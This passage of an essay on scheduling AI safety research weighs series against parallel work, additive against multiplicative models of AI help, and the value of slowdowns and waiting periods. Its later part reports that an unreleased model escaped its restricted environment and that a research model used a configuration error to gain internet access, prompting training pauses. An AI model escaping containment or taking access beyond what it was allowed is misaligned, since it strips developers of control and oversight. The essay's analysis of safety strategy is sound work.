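A group that owns its GPUs can't save compute for later, because any idle month is lost. It can only choose which directions to postpone. For such a group, working in series becomes more attractive as AI assistance improves, because the later directions benefit from it. If each year of progress halves the time a newly started direction takes, the four directions in Case B finish at months 12, 18, 22 and 26. The chance of a success in time then rises from 48% to 54%, which is still below the parallel plan's 60%.

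How much work to leave until later also depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short forum post, compares two models. In the additive one, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. If people contribute 10 units and AI systems later contribute 90, one more unit of human work now adds only 1% to the total.

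In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research done by AI systems, so the value of that research depends on how well people understand the subject. If the total value is human understanding multiplied by AI effort, going from 10 units of understanding to 11 raises it by 10%. According to the post, early research would then be far more valuable, especially work on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is unlikely to make obsolete.

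One commenter agrees that expertise in a problem helps someone supervise AI research on it, but expects this to matter only briefly. The commenter thinks a bigger bottleneck will be that developers can't safely use their most capable models, so early work on scalable oversight would help every other direction. The post's supporters object that nobody can measure whether such methods keep the risk of catastrophe constant, and that only better basic science could change that. Another commenter finds language models useful only for questions he can almost answer himself, because otherwise he can't tell good answers from convincing wrong ones. His experience fits the multiplicative model, at least for the models he was using in 2025.

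I think each model is right about a different kind of research direction. AI effort can largely replace human effort when an automatic test can score a method, as it did in Anthropic's experiments. But when somebody has to judge whether an argument is sound, human understanding limits how much AI effort can help. So it's usually better to postpone the directions that automatic tests can score.

A reply to the post suggests a rough order for the work to be done before AI does most of the research. People should start with whatever is needed to speed up research safely, such as scalable oversight, then take on problems that AI will struggle to accelerate, including conceptual questions and policy, and finally work on theory that a few years of effort might turn into something AI can help with. A group pursuing one direction at a time would therefore work on scalable oversight early, even if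 another direction is slightly more likely to succeed, because finishing the oversight work makes the later directions easier.

Waiting could also mean that AI speeds up capability research before it speeds up safety research. Capability researchers can often tell quickly whether a change has improved a model, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate this research. A safety group that waited for better AI assistance might get it only after the deadline had moved much closer. But capability research's advantage could shrink as models improve, because capability researchers may eventually have to evaluate models on tasks that last weeks or months, while many safety experiments can still use short tasks.

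### What an extra year or two would buy

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the development of AI so that safety work could keep up. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the time for more reliable operations, alignment with human values, interpretability, and longer testing and evaluation.

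The four-direction example gives an idea of how much the extra time would help. Suppose a slowdown guarantees that the time to act can't run out in the first one or two years, after which the chance of it running out is again 2% a month.

| Schedule | No slowdown | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, series | 67% | 76% | 76% |
| Case A, parallel | 60% | 76% | 76% |
| Case B, series | 48% | 61% | 69% |
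| Case B, parallel | 60% | 76% | 76% |

One extra year makes the two schedules equally likely to succeed in Case A, though working in series still saves compute. In Case B, the second year helps only the series plan, because every other plan has already finished its four directions. The other plans would benefit only if there were more work to do. For example, a group in Case A with four more directions as good as the first four could raise its chance of success to 94% by month 24. It could also use the time to check apparent successes.

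The table can't represent theoretical work that needs decades of serial time. In the earlier toy model, a difference of two years could determine whether that work is finished, but only if it was already nearly done.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a year or two is far too little. He writes for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group whose members don't believe researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so this would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

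Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. The disagreement is partly about how much research is left to do. If four directions like those in the example would be enough, a year is valuable. If nobody has started on the right direction yet, researchers would spend most of a year looking for it, which favours trying a wider range of ideas before concentrating.

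The slowdowns so far have been much shorter than a year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its restricted environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began.

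Eleven days was long enough to look for and repair particular security flaws, but much too short for any of the example's research directions, which take at least three months. A short pause therefore helps with work whose steps are already known, but does little for open-ended research unless the company also changes how it divides its compute or staff.

Anthropic has moved staff this way during the six-week delay described earlier. But UA.News reports that smaller-scale research on its models continues, which makes up for part of the delay. The company said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

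*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks may be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but Lifland estimates a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He thinks his model slightly understates that delay.

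Anthropic has adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that applying the longer period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For the 14-day period, his estimates are two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are all medians of very wide ranges.

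In the example's Case A, delaying the deadline by two months raises the series plan's chance of a success in time from 67% to 70%. A two-week delay raises it to 68%, and a three-day delay adds about 0.1 percentage points. A waiting period may also help safety researchers directly. Anthropic's waiting period exempts alignment, security and safety work, so safety researchers can use the newest model two weeks before capability researchers can, which should help them keep their findings up to date.

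Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The post adds that the company had already mentioned the delay in its October stock-market filing, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had simply finished one round of training and would have moved on to later stages anyway.

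OpenAI wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were following similar standards. It proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can monitor their models reliably. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

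If every developer kept to such thresholds, safety research would no longer face a deadline set by capability research. Both schedules in the example would then have their full 76% chance, and a laboratory that waited for a result wouldn't fall behind its rivals. But slow research would still delay the benefits of more capable AI for everyone. With saturated directions, the average wait would be about 30 months in series and 12 in parallel, and developers would have more reason to press for weaker thresholds during the longer wait.
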